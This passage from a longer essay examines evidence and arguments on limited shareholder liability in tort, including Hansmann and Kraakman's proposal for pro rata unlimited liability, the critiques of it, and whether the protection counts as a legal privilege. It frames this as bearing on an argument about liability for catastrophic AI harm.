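Limited liability also has benefits, and the best recent measure of them comes from Canada. Income trusts were listed funds that owned businesses and passed the profits on to investors, mainly to save tax. Because the trusts were not companies, their investors could in principle have been liable for the trusts' debts. Between 2004 and 2006, several provinces passed laws giving these investors the same protection as shareholders. Koskinen, Nguyen and Pandes (2021), in *Does Limited Liability Matter?*, compared 70 trusts before and after the change, with ordinary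 companies and trusts in provinces that had not passed such a law as controls.

The trusts gained market value when the provinces announced the laws. Pension funds and other institutions bought a larger share of them, and the trusts raised more money and invested more. Energy trusts, which need a lot of capital, also became more profitable. This happened even though many lawyers thought investors were in little danger, and nobody had brought a major lawsuit against a listed trust. Koskinen and colleagues therefore regard their results as a lower bound on how much limited liability matters.

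This evidence helps defenders of limited liability. If investors had faced little risk of being held liable, few victims lost compensation when the law changed, and most of the gain must have come from reassuring people who would otherwise not have invested. However, the effects were strongest for energy trusts, which were also the most exposed to an environmental disaster. Some of their gain may have come from protecting investors against having to pay for one.

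The trusts' share prices became more volatile after the change, which suggests that they took more risk. Koskinen and colleagues looked for signs that the trusts were gambling at their lenders' expense and found none, possibly because the trusts had borrowed little. They did not measure accidents or pollution, so the study cannot show whether outsiders were in more danger. A trust could take more risk by drilling in an unproven field, for example, without endangering its neighbours.

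*Limited Liability: Playing It Safe or Going Big?* (Hou 2023) models a trade-off between care and output. Making a firm pay for all its harm encourages care, but it also raises the firm's costs, so the firm produces less. The lost output can be a serious loss if customers and workers gain much more from the firm than it can charge them for, as they may with a monopoly. In a competitive industry the loss is small, because other firms supply what this one does not. The Texas results look like the competitive case, since larger producers took over most of the lost output. The plants in the *Bestfoods* study produced no more after their parent companies gained protection from liability, so no extra output offset the extra pollution.

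### When shareholders did have to pay

Many investors have bought shares without limited liability. In England before 1844, manufacturers struggled to get corporate charters, so many large firms were unincorporated joint stock companies. Their shareholders had joint and several liability, meaning that a creditor could demand a whole debt from any one of them. Hansmann and Kraakman report that there were almost 1,000 such companies by 1844, some with thousands of shareholders, and that investors had been trading shares in them since the seventeenth century. These companies could incorporate from 1844, but limited liability did not become generally available until 1855.

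From 1849 to 1931, California had a milder rule called pro rata liability, under which someone who owned 1% of a company owed 1% of whatever the company could not pay. The state's economy grew anyway. Koskinen and colleagues summarise two studies by the economist Mark Weinstein, who found no significant change in the share prices of Californian companies when limited liability arrived. However, a later study by Bargeron and Lehn found that turnover in Californian companies' shares rose significantly compared with companies elsewhere, which suggests that the old rule had made shares harder to trade.

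American Express was an unlimited-liability association until 1965, and investors actively traded its shares. When it adopted limited liability, the shares became less risky to hold but no more valuable. This is only one company, and less risky shares do not mean a safer business. Shares are less risky when investors can no longer lose their houses as well as their investment, even if the company's conduct stays the same.

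These cases show that stock markets can function under unlimited liability. They provide almost no evidence on whether unlimited liability prevents accidents, because claims by injured strangers were rarely large enough at the time to bankrupt a listed company. Shareholders worried mostly about contractual debts. Weinstein warned that the Californian results might not apply today, because large class actions over injuries were not yet a serious threat to companies in that period.

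Banking provides better evidence on risk-taking. Until the 1930s, most American states and the federal government imposed double liability on bank shareholders. If a bank failed, its shareholders could lose their investment and also owe up to the face value of their shares. Koskinen and colleagues describe a study by the economist Benjamin Esty of American banks from 1900 to 1915, which found that banks with stricter liability held a smaller proportion of risky assets. These banks were also less likely to buy more risky assets when their finances worsened, which is when owners have little left to lose and the strongest reason to gamble.

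The comparison is imperfect because banks could choose between state and federal charters with different liability rules, so cautious owners may have chosen the stricter rules. Also, the people at risk were depositors, who had at least chosen their bank. But the results are what one would expect if owners take fewer risks when they have more to lose, and they show that a limited extra liability can affect how much risk owners take. Courts also developed a procedure for obtaining one judgment against all the shareholders, so collecting the money did not require a separate trial for each.

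### The $4.3 trillion estimate

LoPucki cites an estimate by Simkovic that business owners shifted $4.3 trillion of risk and loss onto others in 2017, more than a fifth of American GDP. LoPucki describes the estimate as conservative and thinks the true figure is probably much higher.

The number comes from an estimate by the accountant Ralph Estes of the costs that American businesses imposed on society without paying for them. Estes combined original research with studies that used different methods and covered different years, and arrived at $2.618 trillion in 1994 dollars. Simkovic adjusted this total for inflation but did not measure the harm again, so the calculation assumes that the real cost stayed the same for more than twenty years, despite changes in the economy, regulation and technology.

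The largest item is $1.2 trillion for price-fixing, monopoly and deceptive advertising. Simkovic concedes that monopoly pricing stretches the idea of an external cost. Without this item, the total would be about $2.3 trillion in 2017 dollars. Estes also included $275 billion for deaths from workplace cancer and $226 billion for the health effects of air pollution.

Simkovic also gives a lower estimate, $897 billion in 2017 dollars, which covers cigarettes, unsafe vehicles, workplace accidents and workplace cancer. Its figure for workplace cancer is exactly the same as the one in Estes's total, so it is not an independent check on that total.

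Neither estimate measures the effect of limited liability. Estes did not separate corporations from other businesses, some of whose owners lack that protection. To find how much of the harm is due to limited liability, one would need to know how much victims could have recovered in court, how much of that sum the firms could not pay, and how much of the shortfall their owners could have paid. Limited liability may make no difference to what some victims recover. For example, a factory that pollutes within its permit may owe its neighbours nothing under any rule about shareholders, and a wealthy company that fixes prices can pay its own damages.

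Even if limited liability had increased all the harm in the $2.3 trillion total by 5–9%, the range Akey and Appel found for ground pollution, the extra harm would have been roughly $110–190 billion a year, less than a twentieth of $4.3 trillion. This calculation is rough, because it leaves out unpaid harm that would have happened anyway and there is no good reason to think that a result about landfills applies to cigarettes or car crashes.

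Simkovic uses Estes's figure more cautiously than LoPucki does, to show that businesses impose large costs on others, enough to cancel out a typical year's economic growth even if Estes's total was five times too high. That supports addressing external costs in general, but it does not measure what abolishing limited liability would save.

### Where are the unpaid victims?

Schley (2020), in *Is Owning Stock an Abnormally Dangerous Activity?*, calls limited liability a "phantom problem". If it did so much damage, Schley argues, there should be many people whom bankrupt companies have injured and not compensated, but such people are hard to find. Insurers, lenders and directors all want a company to stay solvent, so in Schley's view they protect its potential victims too. Schley also cites California, where share prices did not rise when the state adopted limited liability in 1931. They should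 have risen if the new rule had let shareholders push costs onto victims.

The share-price argument is weak. Few Californian companies faced large injury claims in 1931, so shareholders had little liability to shift to others. Simkovic adds that creditors may receive some of the benefit, which share prices would not reflect. Prices did rise in the two more recent cases, when Canadian provinces protected investors in income trusts and when the Supreme Court heard *Bestfoods*.

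Many people who were injured working with asbestos have not been fully compensated. The manufacturer Johns-Manville concealed the dangers of its products for decades. By 1982, it faced more than 16,500 lawsuits and filed for bankruptcy. *Designing Designer Bankruptcy* describes how the company then split into a trust, which took over all the injury claims along with assets to pay them, and a successor company, which kept the operating business. The trust had more than $2 billion, but claims kept coming. By 2019, according to Hou, successful claimants were receiving 5.1% of what they were owed, and no shareholder had been held liable for the rest.

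Manville's victims are an example of those Schley asked about, but it is less clear that the company would have behaved better if its shareholders had been liable. A company that expects to keep a danger secret has little reason to think about who would pay if it came out.

The public can also be an unpaid creditor. Akey and Appel list three companies that went bankrupt owing the government for environmental clean-up: Lyondell ($4.8 billion), Asarco ($3.6 billion) and Chemtura ($2.1 billion). The government recovered only a fraction of each claim. In oil and gas, ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* found that the money set aside in fifteen states would cover less than 2% of an estimated $151.3 billion clean-up bill. Much of this bill is for wells whose owners are still in business and may yet pay, so it measures taxpayers' potential losses.

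Many other shortfalls do not appear in bankruptcy records. When the company with $3 billion settles $10 billion of damage for $2.5 billion, it stays solvent, and the victims appear to have been compensated. Simkovic argues that the prospect of insolvency can persuade victims and regulators to accept less or not to sue. Bankruptcy records also omit companies whose owners dissolve them before anyone sues.

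Something similar happens in everyday lawsuits. *Where's the Insurance in Mass Tort Litigation?* explains that lawyers usually shape ordinary injury claims to fit the defendant's insurance and that the rules encourage both sides to settle within its limits. Someone with $2 million of injuries may therefore sue and settle for $1 million, the most the insurer will pay. Mass torts work differently, so their shortfalls are easier to see.

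Verstein points out that most insolvent companies are small businesses, such as a petrol station that closes without money to clean up contaminated ground. Cases like these rarely attract attention, so the number of famous bankruptcies doesn't show how often injuries go uncompensated.

Schley also quotes the law professor Joseph Grundfest, who in 1992 called the evidence that limited liability makes companies much more willing to take risks "hardly overwhelming". That was reasonable at the time, but the *Bestfoods* and Texas studies both later found that firms do more damage when they can avoid paying for more of it.

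### From pollution to catastrophe

Premise 3 of the argument about AI, that the cap on owners' losses makes firms take more risk, now has direct support, at least for parent companies. But this evidence doesn't establish how large the effect is for catastrophes. Researchers can measure pollution at thousands of plants every year, whereas catastrophes are too rare for this kind of study. If 100 firms each had a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in any year, they would cause an average of one per decade. If limited liability raised each firm's probability by 6%, the average would rise from 1 to 1.06 per decade. No study could detect the difference, yet if each disaster did $1 trillion of harm, the increase would cost an average of $6 billion a year.

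The effect could be larger than 6% when the risk is of a catastrophe. A typical Superfund clean-up costs about $43 million, which many subsidiaries can pay themselves, so the *Bestfoods* ruling made no difference to their parents' expected costs. A catastrophe would bankrupt nearly any subsidiary, and if its parent were worth hundreds of billions of dollars, limited liability would remove a much larger part of the parent's incentive to prevent it. Existing regulation also limited the increase in pollution, and a new technology may have no comparable rules.

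There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect. Pollution can take decades to make people ill, and Hou leaves this out of the model partly because victims often cannot tell which firm was responsible. Managers would have more to fear from a sudden disaster that everyone could trace to their company. Limited liability also explains less of the shortfall once the harm exceeds what even the owners could pay.

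Blowouts in Texas are the closest thing in this evidence to a sudden disaster, and they fell by half or more after producers had to insure. But blowouts are a familiar kind of accident, so insurers could look at a driller's safety record and charge a careless one more. They would have no such record for a kind of accident that has never happened.

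## Hansmann and Kraakman's case for unlimited shareholder liability in tort

If insurers will not cover a new kind of danger, the law could still make a firm's owners pay for the resulting harm. In 1991, Hansmann and Kraakman worked out how a legislature might do this for tort claims against every company, including those with thousands of shareholders.

Hansmann and Kraakman argued that the usual reasons for limited liability in tort are unpersuasive, so its defenders now bear the burden of proof, but they did not claim to have shown that unlimited liability is better. That depends on whether safer conduct would be worth more than the costs of the new rule, including what investors would spend to avoid it, and they thought there was too little evidence to tell. The *Bestfoods* and Texas studies have since measured some of the damage firms do when they can avoid paying for it. The cost of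 avoiding the rule is harder to measure because most attempts would begin only once it was in force.

Hansmann and Kraakman put the burden of proof on the defenders of limited liability, which means the defenders lose if the evidence is inconclusive. They do so because even the defenders generally accept that limited liability encourages excessive risk, and because the benefits said to justify it would mostly survive under the alternative they propose. Someone who thinks that a rule used almost everywhere deserves the benefit of the doubt would put the burden on the critics instead.

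### How the rule would work

Shareholders would owe only the damages that the company could not pay. Suppose a rich investor owns 5% of a hotel company and two hoteliers with almost no money own the rest. A fire does $200 million more damage than the company can pay for. Under joint and several liability, the victims could demand the whole $200 million from the investor. Under pro rata liability, which Hansmann and Kraakman prefer, the investor would owe 5% of it, or $10 million.

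Because of that leniency, the victims go without $190 million if the hoteliers have nothing. Joint and several liability would also have given the investor a strong reason to check that the hotel was safe and properly insured. Hansmann and Kraakman found it hard to choose between the two rules for companies with only a few owners. They chose pro rata liability because it works much better for listed companies and they wanted one rule for all companies.

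Shares change hands every day, so the law must also say which shareholders owe the money. Charging those who held shares when the harm occurred would be hard to evade, but asbestos injured people over ten or twenty years, and anyone who had ever owned a share would remain at risk for life. Charging those who hold shares when the court gives judgment would be simple, but they would have had years to sell or give their shares to people with no money. Hansmann and Kraakman's compromise is an "information-based" date, which is the earliest of these:

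- the day the victims file their claims
- the day the company's managers first become aware that such claims are highly likely
- the day the company dissolves without a successor that has agreed to take on its liabilities.

Managers would announce the date that determines which shareholders are liable for an accident. If they delayed, a court would choose the earliest plausible date. Anyone who bought shares afterwards would owe nothing for that accident, so trading could continue while the earlier shareholders waited for the verdict. Those shareholders could buy retroactive insurance, which covers a loss that has already happened but whose size is uncertain. Such policies exist, and the best-known case followed a fire at an MGM hotel.

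New shareholders would have little reason to settle the case or preserve the company's assets, since the old shareholders would pay any damages the company could not. Hansmann and Kraakman would therefore require managers to protect the old shareholders, for example by insuring the company soon after the date. A shareholder who sold before the managers knew of the danger would owe nothing, even if the company made the mistake that caused the harm while that person held shares. The threat of liability would affect such a shareholder only through the share price, which buyers would mark down for any danger they could see.

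The plan also changes who collects first. Lenders and suppliers would be paid from the company's assets before the victims, who would take what remained and claim the rest from shareholders. In the earlier example, a company with $3 billion in assets owed an unsecured bank $1 billion and had done $3 billion of damage. Under the plan, the bank would recover its full $1 billion. The victims would get $2 billion from the company and claim $1 billion from its shareholders, so someone who owned 1% would owe $10 million. Hansmann and Kraakman reason that shareholders can usually judge and spread the risk of accidents better than lenders can. A company and its lenders could still agree on a different order.

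This ranking benefits the victims only if they collect more than a quarter of what the shareholders owe, because they would have received $2.25 billion by sharing the company's assets equally with the bank.

Hansmann and Kraakman thought collection was practical. Bankruptcy trustees already pursue hundreds or thousands of a failed company's debtors, and the main question for each shareholder would be how many shares they held on the liability date. Anyone who contested the bill and lost would also pay the cost of collecting it. Hansmann and Kraakman also thought the sums would usually be bearable, because they assumed that even a catastrophic judgment would rarely exceed a listed company's value by more than about five times that value. In such a case, a small investor with 5% of a $100,000 portfolio in the company would owe $25,000, besides losing the $5,000 the shares had been worth. An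 institution with 0.2% of its assets in the company would owe 1% of its assets.

Others doubt that collection would be so easy. The legal scholar David Leebron, who shared much of Hansmann and Kraakman's scepticism about limited liability, thought that collecting from the shareholders of a listed company would almost never be worth the cost. LoPucki warns that a claim against a large company might require hundreds of thousands of lawsuits. Hansmann and Kraakman reply that a court need not collect from every shareholder. Institutions owned about 45% of American shares in 1990, and collecting from the largest holders would make the company's owners bear most of the cost of the harm.

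Finally, the rule would apply only to claims filed at least two years after its adoption, which would give shareholders time to spread their investments or buy insurance. Holding them liable for accidents that had already happened would ruin some small investors without preventing any accidents.

### Whether people would still buy shares

Easterbrook and Fischel (1985), in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, set out the standard economic defence of limited liability. They argue that it lets people own small stakes in many companies without watching any of them closely. If a single bankruptcy could take everything an investor owned, each extra company they invested in would add to that risk. Investors would buy into fewer companies and spend more on supervising them. They would also have to keep track of one another's wealth, because richer shareholders would have to pay the debts that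 poorer ones couldn't.

Shares would also no longer have a single market price to show how well a company was doing, because the same share would be worth less to a millionaire, whom creditors would pursue, than to someone with nothing to lose. Takeovers would become harder, since the bidder is usually richer than the sellers. Easterbrook and Fischel value takeovers because the threat of one keeps managers efficient. They also fear that managers would turn down risky but worthwhile projects to protect shareholders who could no longer spread their risks.

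Most of this argument depends on joint and several liability. Under the pro rata rule, what a shareholder owes depends on the size of the holding, not on other shareholders' wealth. A share therefore carries almost the same expected cost for everyone and can have one price. Diversification also becomes more valuable. If shareholders owed $5 for each $1 invested, an investor with 5% of a $100,000 portfolio in the company would owe $25,000, while one with the whole portfolio in it would owe $500,000. LoPucki rejects the pro rata rule on other grounds but agrees that it solved the problems of diversification and of shareholders monitoring one another.

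The rule would still make it more expensive for dangerous companies to raise money, which is its purpose. Large stakes in them would also become less attractive, so there would be fewer takeovers and fewer big shareholders to supervise managers. Hansmann and Kraakman accept this as a real loss but expect it to be small compared with the gain in safety. They also do not expect small investors to leave the stock market, because people already risk unlimited liability whenever they drive, and few buy insurance with exceptionally high limits.

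Easterbrook and Fischel also argued that the survival of limited liability suggests it suits large companies and their lenders. They could contract around the rule, as small companies and their lenders often do with personal guarantees, but they rarely do. This is evidence only about people who negotiate with the company, which the victims of its accidents don't do.

Easterbrook and Fischel acknowledged that involuntary creditors are not compensated for the risk they bear, which they called "a real cost of limited liability", but argued that insurance reduces this cost. A company may buy more coverage than its assets are worth to reassure managers who fear bankruptcy, and the insurer will charge more if the company is reckless. They accepted that insurers may refuse to cover risks likely to cause many losses at once, and that policies exclude very large losses. Their argument therefore works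 much better for traffic accidents than for catastrophes.

### Shareholders who control nothing

Hansmann and Kraakman argue that if shareholders' lack of control excused them from paying for a company's harm, it would excuse the company too. It may seem unfair or pointless to charge a retired teacher with ten shares for a gas leak the teacher could not prevent, but shareholders already bear any judgment the company pays, through the value of their shares. If a company worth $2 billion does $3 billion of damage, its shareholders lose the first $2 billion this way. If lack of control is a reason to spare them the last $1 billion, it is equally a reason to spare them the first $2 billion. The objection would therefore exempt listed companies from tort law altogether, which hardly anyone supports.

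The reply shows that shareholders' lack of control cannot explain why their liability should stop at the amount invested. A defender of limited liability needs another reason, such as that shareholders chose to risk only their investment. That reason is weak against the victims, who did not agree to the limit. It is stronger as an argument that shareholders deserve fair warning, which the two-year delay partly addresses.

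Hansmann and Kraakman expect that charging passive shareholders would improve safety through share prices. If investors had to pay for harm that a company couldn't cover, they would want to know more about companies' dangers and would pay less for shares in a reckless one. A low share price hurts managers, whose pay often depends on it, and attracts buyers who might replace them. Easterbrook and Fischel rely on the same pressure when they argue that takeovers discipline managers. But the pressure might be weakest in dangerous companies, because unlimited liability would make large stakes in them less attractive.

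Even if managers ignored the share price, fewer dangerous companies would get started under unlimited liability, because investors would demand a higher return from them. Hansmann and Kraakman concede that the rule would do little to change how existing companies behave if managers cared only about growth and avoiding bankruptcy. They call that view of managers "not a completely indefensible position", though they think most of the evidence is against it.

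Hansmann and Kraakman suspect that many people support limited liability because it protects companies from excessive jury awards, though they seldom say so. They consider it a poor safeguard because it cuts off deserved awards as readily as excessive ones. If damages are too high, courts or legislatures can reduce them directly. Hansmann and Kraakman would also let courts award less against a small family firm, whose owners cannot spread the risk, than against a listed company. They suggest that judges might even become more careful if they knew that individuals would have to pay. This suggestion and the fear that judges would look for even wealthier defendants are both guesses about how judges think.

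### Owners with nothing to take

Even under unlimited liability, personal bankruptcy would limit what shareholders pay. Owners could therefore protect their savings by putting them in a spouse's name or a trust, or they could sell the company to someone with few other assets. Hansmann and Kraakman call such buyers "high rollers" and consider them a more serious threat to their proposal than any effect on the stock market.

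Under unlimited liability, a risk-taker could still buy a chemical plant mostly with borrowed money. After an accident, the lenders would be paid before the victims, and the owner would have little left to take. A large company could also break itself up, for example by selling each of its oil tankers to a different person and hiring the ships back. Hansmann and Kraakman quote a 1990 newspaper report that, after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, a Texas oil trader offered to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, for a fee of at least 20 cents a barrel. The trader planned to sell up and move to Switzerland, out of reach of American courts.

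Hansmann and Kraakman doubt that there are enough high rollers to take over whole industries. A high roller would need enough money to attract lenders but little more, the skill to run a hazardous business, and a willingness to risk personal ruin. Specialised plant is also poor security for a loan because it is worth much less to anyone else, so the buyer of a chemical factory would have to put up a lot of cash. This argument is weaker for a software start-up that rents its computers and needs little money to start.

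Tankers, lorries and hotels are easier to borrow against, since other firms can use them. Hansmann and Kraakman point out that such standard assets are also easy to regulate. In those industries they would rely on safety rules, compulsory insurance or liability for the companies that hire the tankers. Courts could also treat lenders as owners when a loan was plainly meant to avoid liability.

Easterbrook and Fischel had argued that if courts made the owner of a large taxi fleet pay for harm done by any of its cabs, people who owned only one cab would have lower costs, because only they could limit their losses. Small operators might then replace large ones, which tend to carry more insurance, and victims would be no better off. LoPucki objects that this amounts to arguing that neither kind of company should pay its debts. Under Hansmann and Kraakman's rule, owners of a single cab would be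 liable too, and would have an advantage only if they were poor.

They insisted on a general rule because firms would reorganise themselves around any exception. If the law covered only companies with up to 25 shareholders, many would arrange to have 26. If a parent were liable only for subsidiaries it owned outright, it could avoid liability by selling 5% of each to the public. In practice, they expected that most of the shareholders who paid would be parent companies and the owners of firms with few shareholders. Listed companies would rarely face claims so large that their own shareholders had to contribute.

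Companies can also evade liability under the present rule, usually more cheaply, by putting dangerous work in a subsidiary, without finding a buyer or giving up control. This frequent, cheap evasion should be weighed against evasion under unlimited liability, which would probably be rarer but do more economic damage each time because it would put businesses in the hands of the wrong owners.

### Shareholders beyond the courts' reach

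Two law professors took up Hansmann and Kraakman's challenge to defend limited liability. Grundfest (1992), in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability*, accepted the proposal's aim for the sake of argument but contended that capital markets would defeat the proposal. Shares in dangerous companies would move to investors from whom no court could collect. Other investors could use financial contracts to get much the same risks and returns without owning the shares.

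The incentive to move the shares would be small but constant. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm. Its owners would face an expected bill of $40 million a year for the $40 billion that the firm couldn't cover, or 0.4% of the value of their shares. An investor whom no court could reach would save that 0.4% every year and could outbid other investors.

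Hansmann and Kraakman (1992), in *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability*, proposed a response to each way around liability that Grundfest described. A company could replace most of its shares with convertible bonds, which are loans that the holder can exchange for shares. Hansmann and Kraakman would let courts treat the bonds as shares whenever a company had used them to evade liability. If an investment bank set up a fund that owned only shares in one dangerous company, they would have courts make the fund's investors pay. To address the concern that small shareholders are not worth pursuing, they proposed federal legislation that would put all the claims in one court and charge shareholders for the cost of collection.

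Hansmann and Kraakman admitted that foreign shareholders were the hardest case. If an investor's own country refuses to enforce an American judgment, no reform of American law can make that investor pay. They suggested that in dangerous industries at least 60% of a company's shareholders should be people or institutions that American courts could reach, unless the company bought a very large amount of insurance. They called the 60% figure arbitrary, and they agreed with Grundfest that foreigners could get around the rule by investing through an American fund unless the law took account of who owned the fund.

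Hansmann and Kraakman cited the American corporate income tax as evidence that markets do not defeat every such rule. Companies can deduct interest but not dividends from their taxable profits, so they have a strong reason to replace shares with debt. Yet after many decades they still paid substantial dividends, and the government still collected the tax. The comparison is evidence against the claim that companies would do away with shares, but it does not answer Grundfest's main point, that the remaining shares would move to people whom courts could not reach.

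In the United States, each state has its own tort and company law. Hansmann and Kraakman had suggested that a single state could adopt their rule and apply it to shareholders everywhere. Alexander (1992), in *Unlimited Shareholder Liability Through a Procedural Lens*, objected that the law of the state where a company is incorporated decides what its shareholders owe. She also argued that a court has no constitutional power over a passive shareholder who lives in another state and has done nothing in the state where the court sits.

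Hansmann and Kraakman (1992), in *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability*, answered with the example of an invented chemical company, "Union Carbicide". Its subsidiary in Illinois has $20 million, and a gas leak there does $10 billion of damage. The parent has net assets of $5 billion, and both companies are incorporated in Delaware. If Delaware law governs what shareholders owe, the victims get $20 million. If Illinois can apply its own rule of unlimited liability, they can take the parent's $5 billion and claim almost $5 billion more from the parent's shareholders. A Massachusetts investor with $50,000 of stock in a $100 million portfolio would lose the stock and owe nearly $50,000 more, for a total loss of about 0.1% of the portfolio.

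Hansmann and Kraakman argued that Delaware should not be able to decide how much people in Illinois recover, since it can attract companies by protecting owners at the expense of victims who live elsewhere. They had precedents from 1901 and 1914, when the Supreme Court let California apply its old rule of pro rata shareholder liability to companies incorporated in other states. They argued that Illinois courts could have power over distant shareholders because these investors had chosen to profit from business in Illinois and the company would defend the case on their behalf.

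Even so, Hansmann and Kraakman conceded that one state's power to regulate another's companies was unsettled, and that federal legislation would be better. Alexander had herself described a federal law that could work, so her objection applies to a state acting alone and not to the general proposal.

The replies make the plan look workable but much less simple. It began as a rule about who pays, but now needed a federal statute, new court procedures, checks on who owns shares in dangerous industries and power to treat some bonds as shares. Someone would also have to decide which industries were dangerous, much as safety regulators already do. Hansmann and Kraakman admitted, "Maybe such a regime would not be worth the candle", but added that maybe it would. They thought the answer depended on how the plan compared with doing nothing and with regulating companies directly.

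### What the $10 billion firm would do

With limited liability, the $10 billion firm in the earlier example would not spend $20 million to halve a 0.1% yearly risk of a $50 billion disaster, or $300 million to halve the same risk of a $1 trillion disaster. Now suppose that strict liability applies, managers act in the owners' interest, and the owners are liable without limit. Suppose also that the owners can pay up to $50 billion, five times the firm's value, on top of what the firm has.

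| | Harm of $50 billion | Harm of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of the precaution | $20 million | $300 million |
| Yearly saving to the firm under limited liability | $5 million | $5 million |
| Yearly saving to the firm and its owners under unlimited liability | $25 million | $30 million |
| Yearly saving to society | $25 million | $500 million |
| Harm left unpaid under limited liability | $40 billion | $990 billion |
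| Harm left unpaid under unlimited liability | None | $940 billion |

In the $50 billion case, the rule works as its supporters hope. The firm and its owners could lose the full $50 billion, so halving the risk cuts their expected loss by 0.05% of that, or $25 million a year. They would buy the precaution, and if the disaster happened anyway, the victims would be paid in full.

In the $1 trillion case, the most they could lose is $60 billion. The precaution would save them $30 million a year, which is six times as much as before but only a tenth of what the precaution costs. A negligence rule would raise the saving to $60 million, still only a fifth of the cost. The victims would recover six cents on the dollar instead of one.

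Hansmann and Kraakman's argument that collection would be easy rests on the assumption that excess harm rarely goes beyond about five times a firm's value, so it does not carry over to a far larger disaster. For the $300 million precaution to pay for itself under strict liability, $600 billion would have to be at stake, and the owners would have to supply $590 billion of that, or 59 times the value of the firm. The small investor with $5,000 in the company would owe $295,000, almost three times the value of the whole portfolio.

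Some owners could pay far more than five times their stake. An institution with 0.2% of its assets in the company would owe 59 times its stake, or 11.8% of its assets. If institutions like this held all the shares, the firm might have enough reason to buy the precaution. But a $1 trillion disaster would probably reduce the value of their other investments just when they had to pay, and many of them hold ordinary people's pensions. A founder whose fortune is mostly in the company could not pay anything close to 59 times the stake. If the firm were a subsidiary and only its parent could pay, the parent would need to be worth about $600 billion for the precaution to break even.

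Unlimited liability could therefore help most with disasters that would ruin a firm but not its owners, especially when a rich parent company has put its dangerous work in a small subsidiary. Premise 1 needs a plausible alternative rule under which the owners would have paid, and unlimited liability is such a rule for these disasters. It would not be enough for much larger ones. A regulator could require the $300 million precaution even if nobody had $600 billion to lose, but would first have to establish that the precaution was worth the money.

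## Whether limited liability in tort is a privilege

Premise 2 of the argument about AI is that owners' protection comes from the law and not from any agreement with the people they might injure. Critics often shorten this by calling limited liability a privilege, and they have long used the word as a reason to regulate companies. In *In Defense of the Corporation*, Hessen (1979) counted at least seven times that the consumer advocate Ralph Nader had claimed in print that companies receive special privileges from the state. Critics like Nader concluded that companies should accept special restrictions in exchange, but Hessen answered that this conclusion fails if the privileges do not exist.

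Someone who calls limited liability a privilege may mean that the law creates it, that it is a subsidy (worth money to owners at other people's expense), or that it exempts owners from a rule that would otherwise make them pay. One of these can be true without the others. The law requires drivers to keep to one side of the road without subsidising anyone. A person who does not have to pay a stranger's debts is better off than one who does, but is not exempt from anything, because no rule would have made them pay.

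### What victims cannot do

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld developed a more exact vocabulary for such disputes. In *Fundamental Legal Conceptions* (1919), he arranged legal relations in pairs, so that when one person holds one side of a pair, someone else holds the other.

| One side has | The other side has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A right | A duty | The victim has a right to damages, and the company has a duty to pay them |
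| A privilege | A "no-right" | A landowner may walk on her own land, and her neighbour has no right that she stay off it |
| A power | A liability | A victim who wins in court can have the company's property seized |
| An immunity | A disability | The same victim cannot have a shareholder's house seized |

In these terms, limited liability is both an immunity of shareholders and a corresponding legal disability of victims. Any extension of the immunity therefore reduces what victims can collect.

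But everyone has immunities of this kind. A bank cannot seize a woman's car because her neighbour has stopped paying his mortgage. Hohfeld noted that "privilege" comes from a Roman term for a special law that favoured some people over the common rule, and that English speakers still use it for any special advantage, including an immunity. He found that the word more often just means that someone has no duty. Critics of limited liability mean the word in the Roman sense, so they have to show that a common rule would otherwise make shareholders pay.

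### Why owners need a statute against strangers

Many defenders of the free market argue that companies need no favour from the state to limit what they owe to lenders. The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard argued in *Power and Market* (1970) that investors could announce that they would pay nothing beyond their stake, and lenders could decide whether to lend on those terms. Hessen thought that company law merely adds to each loan a term the parties would have agreed to anyway. As Hessen conceded, neither account works for a pedestrian hit by a company's van, who has agreed to nothing. If the ordinary rule would make the company's owners pay for the injury, only the law can exempt them.

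Statutes explicitly limit shareholders' liability. The Model Business Corporation Act, a template for state legislation, provides that shareholders are not personally liable for the company's liabilities unless their own conduct or a term in its founding documents makes them so. The state that charters a company usually decides how far this protection goes. Delaware earns about $2 billion a year from chartering companies, a business that Verstein compares to "selling indulgences".

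A defender can reply that anyone may set up a company by filing a form, so the law favours nobody in particular. This is a good answer to the complaint that rulers used to reserve charters for their friends. Open access also makes the protection fair between businesses, but it does not help the pedestrian. *What, Me Worry?* (2012) finds that American state legislatures gave "scant consideration" to tort victims when they created the limited liability company, a newer and more flexible form of business that now competes with the corporation.

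### The case that shareholders owe nothing to begin with

Hessen accepted that contract could not explain limited liability in tort, but denied that it was therefore a privilege. Centuries ago, English courts made masters pay for wrongs their servants committed at work, a doctrine known as *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"). The master had personally hired, instructed and supervised the servant. Making the master pay gave the victim someone with money to sue and gave masters a reason to choose servants carefully. Courts later extended the doctrine to business partners, who also choose and supervise their employees. Hessen saw no reason to extend it to shareholders who do neither. In his view, passive shareholders would owe tort victims nothing even without a limited liability statute, so the statute gives them no privilege.

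The libertarian legal writer Stephan Kinsella goes further. Kinsella (2011), in *Corporate Personhood, Limited Liability, and Double Taxation*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for their own wrongs, so that anyone who wants to charge a shareholder for a driver's carelessness has to explain why. Kinsella considers two possible reasons and rejects both:

- Shareholders finance the company. But many bought their shares from an earlier holder and never gave the company a penny, while customers, lenders and suppliers all help to keep it going, and nobody proposes to charge them for its accidents.
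- Shareholders elect the directors. But some shares carry no vote, a small shareholder's vote almost never decides anything, and unions and large creditors may have more influence. Nor does a right of control make someone responsible for every misuse of a thing: the owner of a stolen knife is not guilty of the thief's murder.

Schley reaches a similar result from ordinary tort law. American courts impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, and Schley argues that the activity that leaves victims unpaid is deciding how much money and insurance the company holds, which is a job for directors and officers. In Schley's view, shareholders should pay only if they control that decision and make it carelessly.

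These arguments take control as the test of responsibility, but the law has never relied on control alone. Verstein explains that the usual reason for making employers pay is that people who control a business and benefit from it should bear its costs, or they will hire others to do profitable harm. Shareholders partly fit that description, because the company ultimately works for their profit and together they choose its board. Thompson (1994), in *Unpacking Limited Liability*, found that American law considers both control and benefit. Some statutes make managers pay for certain violations whether or not they own shares, while veil piercing makes shareholders liable because they stand to gain, even if they cannot control the firm.

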